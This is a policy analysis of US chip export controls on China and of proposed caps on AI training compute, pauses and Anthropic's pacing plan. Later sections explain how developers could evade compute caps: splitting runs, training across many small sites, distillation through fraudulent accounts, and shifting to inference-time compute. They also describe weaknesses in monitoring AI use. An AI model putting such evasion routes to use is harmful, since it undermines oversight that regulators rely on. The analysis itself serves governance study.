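Rented computing is a much larger substitute. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented computing at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than the combined computing of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March.

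Renting also gives the US government more control than any other substitute. A cloud company knows who its customers are and can cut them off, but the US government can't shut down a Huawei data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Congress and the administration might have left renting open for this reason, since it let them see what Chinese companies were doing and gave them leverage to use later. The Megaspeed affair gives reason to doubt how much officials actually saw.

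By closing the rental route, the November rule could therefore push Chinese companies towards Huawei chips, which the US government likes even less. The break-even test shows how much switching it would take for the rule to backfire. Suppose a unit of computing on a Huawei chip does 1.5 times as much harm as a rented unit, because the United States can neither see it nor cut it off. The break-even share is then two thirds, so if the rule removed all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, Huawei would have to replace about 1.9 million of them. That would take 2.5 million extra 910Cs, which is 2.7 times as many as Huawei had sold by March 2026, and it already can't meet demand. If it could supply only 500,000 extra chips, each unit of its computing would have to be more than seven times as harmful as a rented one for the rule to backfire.

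The rule will probably not end all rental of computing power to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the Commerce Department has few tools to restrict remote access to data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip domestically to an American company isn't an export. Chinese customers might move to those data centres, where US authorities could monitor them more easily. American companies can also keep running Chinese open-weight models for their own customers. Bresnick argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that this helps those models spread.

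The companies affected expect to lose computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors in November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when Tencent could train its next models. Alibaba said only that the rule could affect some of its overseas data-centre plans. Executives have little reason to volunteer bad news to shareholders, so Lau's remark is fairly good evidence that Tencent had no equally good substitute ready. But both companies spoke within days of the announcement, when they could only guess how they would adapt.

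### Training with less, and training on American models

A company that can't get more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek became the best-known example when it reported that the final training run of V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at chip rental prices, excluding research and earlier experiments. Rivals were thought to spend far more. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to find such workarounds, and so encouraged an innovation system independent of the West.

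The controls probably sped this up, but every AI company wants cheaper training, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can copy them. A company with seven times as many chips can use the same methods on all of them. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, so the model still relied on American hardware.

The other shortcut is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of what the stronger model learned without repeating the computation used to train it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

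Distillation hurts American developers, who pay for research that competitors then copy. It may also spread capabilities to models with weaker guardrails. Chip controls can't stop it, because a competitor needs accounts rather than chips to ask a model 16 million questions. But AI companies can check accounts and block suspicious ones. Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because a developer can only copy answers from a model that already exists.

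### Factories for older chips

The 2022 equipment controls targeted advanced chips and did not cover most tools for older, "mature" processes, generally those with features of 28 nanometres or more. Chips made with these processes go into cars, household appliances and weapons. China has built many factories for them, and Western governments worry that cheap Chinese chips will drive other manufacturers out of business and leave everyone dependent on China. If the controls caused China to build these factories, they created a new risk while reducing another.

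The timing suggests that the export controls caused little of the growth in capacity for older chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, announced four large mature-process factories between July 2020 and August 2022, before the October 2022 controls, with planned investment of about $26 billion. SMIC's total capacity, most of it for older chips, grew by 19% in 2021, 15% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 18% in 2024. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that it reached the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier.

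This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't settle the question. Chip demand boomed in 2021 and slumped in 2023, so growth might have slowed more in 2023 without the controls. The United States had also put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020, cutting it off from equipment for the most advanced chips and giving it an early reason to concentrate on older ones. The 2022 controls clearly didn't start the expansion, but they may have helped sustain it.

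### Do the controls build up Huawei?

The best-known critic has been Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. He argues that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but others make it too. Asia Society reports that some experts think broad restrictions also weaken American companies without clear security gains.

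Supporters answer that the controls are meant to limit China's AI rather than to protect the American chip industry, and that China has less computing power, of lower quality, than it would have had without them. Feith calls computing China's "principal chokepoint". Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese developers, wants stricter controls. It argues that AI may soon help build better AI, and that the country with more computing power at that point could gain a lasting lead.

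Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, modelled both policies. It estimated how many times larger the installed computing in the United States would be than the total available to Chinese companies:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
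| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Within each column, strict controls leave China further behind, but the critics argue that the policy determines which column applies. If they are completely right, strict controls make Chinese chip production take off, and a looser policy would have kept it weak. The comparison is then between the bottom-right cell of the table and the middle cell of the top row, which both show a fivefold gap in 2030. On these figures, the controls would have made no difference to the computing gap in 2030, but they would not have backfired, and the United States would have had a larger lead in the meantime.

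China would still be in a stronger position in one respect in the first case, because it would own the factories. In the second, much of its computing would depend on American suppliers who could withdraw it. China's chip industry might also keep growing after 2030. This is the most serious version of the critics' argument, and it depends on how both countries' industries develop over a decade or more, which nobody can forecast well. A production surge bigger than Rhodium's optimistic scenario would also change the result.

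It is hard to tell how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. But the years before 2022 aren't a clean baseline, because the United States began restricting Huawei itself in 2019. There is also no China without controls to compare against.

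The Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency, but Chinese AI companies mostly bought Nvidia chips, which were faster and came with software their engineers already knew. Critics of the export controls rightly point out that losing access to Nvidia's best chips gave these companies a reason to buy Huawei's and to fix the problems with Huawei's software. Tao, in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in sales of Nvidia's H200 to speed up this change.

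However, Huawei already sells about as many chips as it can produce, so in the short run extra demand mostly raises prices and makes buyers wait longer. The higher profits can pay for research and new factories, but those take years and still need equipment. Restricting that equipment reduces the supply of Chinese chips. A government worried about Huawei could therefore relax the controls on finished Nvidia chips, which increase demand for Chinese ones, and tighten the controls on equipment, as Fedasiuk and Torres recommend for older lithography machines.

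The fall in Chinese chip designers' share prices fits this. The November rule should have helped these companies by cutting off their customers' access to rented Nvidia chips, but it also made foreign factories harder for them to use. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX fell to their lowest since listing, before recovering slightly. Biren said it had already moved to domestic suppliers. Investors apparently thought scarce factory space would hurt these companies more than extra demand would help them, at least for now.

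Selling more American chips might not have stopped China's push for self-sufficiency either. In 2025, after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. If the Chinese government would have reserved much of the market for Huawei anyway, the controls caused less of Huawei's sales growth than they seem to have.

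### How far behind are Chinese models?

Supporters of the controls often cite the lag between Chinese and American models as proof that the substitutes are weak. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the current lag at six to nine months and the American computing advantage at about sevenfold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at ninefold.

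Others see hardly any lag. A Stanford University report in April 2026 concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). In August 2026, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models but well behind in semiconductors (*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*). The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a Chinese model can match American ones on a popular benchmark and still do worse on long, difficult tasks.

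The lag is smaller than the difference in computing would suggest. The computing used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a seventh of the computing would be about 16 months behind if nothing else mattered. A lag of six to nine months implies that efficient methods, distillation and a narrower focus have roughly halved the expected lag. This estimate is crude, because a company can put a larger share of its chips into a single model, but it suggests substantial leakage.

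The controls also don't account for all of the remaining lag. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they have far more money. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

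The controls have so far deprived China of computing power that it has not been able to replace, so by the US government's own measure they have probably not backfired yet. The November rule is a better test than most because it removes a large and roughly known amount of computing power at once. If Tencent and its competitors delay their next models, substitutes were as scarce as supporters of the controls claim. If they release the models on time, it will matter whether they used Huawei's chips, data centres in the United States or undeclared chips.

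## Proposed caps on training compute

A cap on training compute would limit how much computation a developer could use to train one AI model, however many chips it owned, whereas export controls limit how many chips a country can buy. No government has imposed a training compute cap, so the evidence here is theory and measured trends rather than data on how people responded to one.

Existing laws use training compute only to decide which rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. State laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly what 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of their top speed. A developer that exceeds these thresholds can continue training if it meets the duties.

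Other proposals would set an actual cap. The campaign group PauseAI wants to halt development of general models that use more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, have more than a trillion parameters, or are likely to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023 (PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could eventually approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do rocket launches.

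In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Developers would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and the department's secretary could adjust the threshold over time (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The permit system would act as a cap at whatever level the department stopped granting permits.

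### Better algorithms

Suppose a law fixes the cap at 10^26 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, algorithms would be 27 times as efficient, so a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

The true rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a factor of 2.8 a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They found that algorithmic progress doubled effective computing power about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but their data end in 2023, and AI now does much more of the research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as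 fast with AI's help.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run at the cap equals after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 range) | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2.8 times (central estimate) | 22 × 10^26 |
| 3 times (the example above) | 27 × 10^26 |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the range) | 147 × 10^26 |
| 7.8 times (central estimate at double speed) | about 480 × 10^26 |

The last row is a guess at the effect of AI assistance. METR's finding covers one company's models as a whole, not algorithms alone, and a cap would also limit the AI providing that assistance.

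A cap would slow progress more than these figures suggest, because most of the gain would have come without one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, or 2.3 doublings a year. Better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1.5 doublings a year. A cap removes the growth in compute but leaves the gains from algorithms, so progress that used to take one year takes about two and a half.

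Only the extra algorithmic progress that the cap causes counts as substitution. If developers responded by raising their yearly gain from 2.8 times to 4 times, they would add half a doubling a year, replacing about 22% of what the cap took away. The cap would then backfire only if a doubling from algorithms did at least 4.5 times as much harm as a doubling from larger runs.

If a cap pushes companies to improve their algorithms instead of training larger models, the substitute could well do somewhat more harm. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but an employee can leave the company knowing a better algorithm, and once it spreads, everyone needs less computing to train a comparable model. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 32,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,500 in three years. PauseAI also supports a halt to algorithmic improvements,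 but concedes that it would be harder to enforce because hardware is easier to trace than software.

### Does algorithmic progress need compute?

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes computing power. If a law or a chip shortage limited those experiments enough to halve the pace of algorithmic progress, the 27-fold gain in the example would fall to about 5.2-fold, and the 22-fold gain to about 4.7-fold. How much progress would slow depends on whether more research labour, human or AI, can make up for fewer experiments.

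Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common model, research output *R* depends on computing power *K* and labour *L*. If both have equal weight:

*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

AI researchers might raise *L* from 1 to 10 while *K* stays at 1. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.3 and keeps growing as labour grows. If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.8 and can never reach 2, however much labour grows, because the experiments become the bottleneck. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

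Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model, which accounts for the fact that leading AI models are growing, so a realistic experiment needs more compute each year. Data from four companies, two of them founded after 2020, are too limited to settle which result is right.

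Even the second result may not do much to support a cap on single runs. If no one may train above 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for a realistic experiment stops growing, while companies can keep buying chips to run more experiments. Compute would constrain research more tightly only if the law also limited the compute used for research.

More recent theory leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, and more capable AI leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do. But the model covers only AI's thinking work, and the paper notes that the need for computing to run experiments could still hold progress back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two possible bottlenecks, high-quality data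 and computing for the final training run.

### Can small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that extra computing buys less and less, so developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They start from a measured relationship between training compute *C* and loss, which is how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of computing can bring a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, below 1.7. One analysis compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then narrows, because both developers benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms and the richer one has less left to gain.

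The same formula can be applied to a cap. Suppose the largest run today is 10^26 FLOP, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, and runs without a cap would grow fivefold a year. The loss above the 1.7 floor would be:

| Years after the cap | With the cap | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

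On these assumptions, the cap makes the most difference in about its fourth year and less after that. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large gaps a "governance window", in which a few organisations can study powerful models before everyone has them. They conclude that limits on total compute may not stop frontier abilities from spreading, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

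A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal, because a model has to learn arithmetic to predict even the few words in a text that depend on it. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that their model may not hold when AI learns by trial and error or from data it generates itself, which is how developers now get many of their gains. Their evidence from real models is mixed. The gap between the best models and those that were cheap to use had narrowed sharply, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap was steady or growing.

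### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question, by reasoning at length or trying many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes many attempts. The EU's threshold doesn't count compute used to run the model, and neither did the US reporting rule, now revoked.

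This substitute requires a lot of computing at scale. If a hundredfold cut in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in computing per answer, an answer that took 10^15 FLOP would take 10^17. The computing saved in training is enough for about a billion such answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a military laboratory or a criminal group might need only a few thousand answers.

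The use of AI models is also harder to monitor than training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, usually for a customer the data centre knows, whereas use consists of millions of small requests, and inspecting them intrudes on people's privacy. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at this stage and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against a capable government running its own models. Control is weakest when people run models on their own machines.

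### Copied, scattered and older models

A cap would make distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, more attractive because it needs less computing, though it is still mainly a way to catch up. If a developer distils a hosted model into an open-weight one, the result is harder to control. Lawmakers can write rules that cover distilled models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

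Developers could also split training into several runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting where the last one stopped, amount to one run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU avoids this loophole by counting cumulative compute, but a regulator then has to trace which earlier models a model was built from, perhaps through several companies. Ansari cites other methods that complicate the count, such as reusing parts of old models or expanding a small model into a larger one.

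Of all the responses to a cap, splitting a training run across sites is the one most clearly harder to monitor than what it replaces. About 42 sites with 760 H100s each, roughly the size at which the November chip rule begins to require a licence, could together train a 10^26 FLOP model in three months if the links between them were fast enough, though in practice the links would slow training down. Belfield proposes sending coded challenges to random chips, which a chip busy with secret training might fail to answer in time, but concedes that advances in distributed training, or much better algorithms, would weaken the case for regulating by compute.

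The easiest response to a cap is to do more with existing models. Software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to check its work can make it much more capable without any more training. A cap would leave existing models in use, much as the Clean Air Act left old boilers running, and would keep them valuable for longer. Hosted models would be no harder to monitor than they are now, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. However, defenders would have more time to learn an old model's weaknesses than they get when a new one arrives every few months.

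### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case that it would. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would do harm in three ways:

1. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting mistakes. A pause would confine them to models they already understand.
2. Chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could suddenly train much larger models, which would leave little time to find and fix problems.
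3. Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, led by the people who care least about safety.

Belrose wrote when GPT-4 was the strongest model and researchers could already make it behave fairly well. The first argument is weaker now, because a cap at today's level would let researchers study models that are far more capable than GPT-4 and less well understood. It still applies to PauseAI's proposal, which sets the limit at GPT-4, though PauseAI would allow some larger training runs if developers could show that the runs were safe.

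The second argument, often called the overhang argument, is that training runs would jump in size when a pause ended. Belrose expects the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, so chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause but only 2.3 times after a three-year pause. The jump could be much larger if companies kept buying chips at the old rate to serve customers. Runs that would have grown fivefold a year could then grow 125-fold at once after a three-year pause. Better algorithms would add little to the jump, because developers would already have been using them in smaller runs.

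Even a 125-fold increase in training compute would only bring developers back to roughly where they would have been without the pause, unless the pause had sped up algorithmic progress. They would also lose three years of experience with the models in between. Nobody knows how likely such an increase is. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* accepts that steady progress might be safer than a pause followed by a rush, but says we do not know whether a rush would follow.

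Governments could lift the cap gradually. If they raised it tenfold each year after a three-year freeze, training runs would take about seven years to return to the old trend. Belrose doubts they would manage this, because rivals outside the pause would be catching up and the decision would become a political fight. That worry seems fair for a pause by one country, and PauseAI itself says that a national pause, or a badly enforced international one, might be worse than none.

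PauseAI wants a treaty that tracks chip sales and sanctions countries that cheat. The treaty would also pause improvements in hardware, and the pause would end only once developers know how to build safe AI. These terms answer the overhang argument in principle, but they require far more control over ordinary technology than a cap on a few training runs would. Belrose opposes even a successful global pause, arguing that the body needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

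A narrower response is to put a hard cap on all the computing a company uses for research. A proposal might also tax research computing below the cap and keep a limit on single training runs as a backstop. Small runs and experiments would count towards the total, so developers would gain less by splitting their work into smaller runs or shifting to algorithmic research. But the same chips can both run experiments and serve customers. Inspectors would need access inside the companies to tell these uses apart, and the companies would have an incentive to label research as customer use.

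### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that safety work needed time to keep up with AI's abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace. In the same piece, he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

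Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait a set time before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

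The obvious substitute during the wait is the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model would do as much as they would in 10.5 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by only 3.5 days. A 90-day wait delays it by about 22 days. This is substantial leakage, but it seems unlikely to backfire within the company, because staff know the old model better and have had longer to find its faults. Rivals that don't wait are the larger problem, which is why Amodei wants a law.

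Critics mostly think the plan is too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier likened it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour near a cliff hidden in fog. Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If today's AI is six generations of models away from a dangerous one, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to set an example it also pushes others to race. Amodei has said the 14-day wait may get longer, and that Anthropic will postpone its next model again if its safety work isn't good enough by January.
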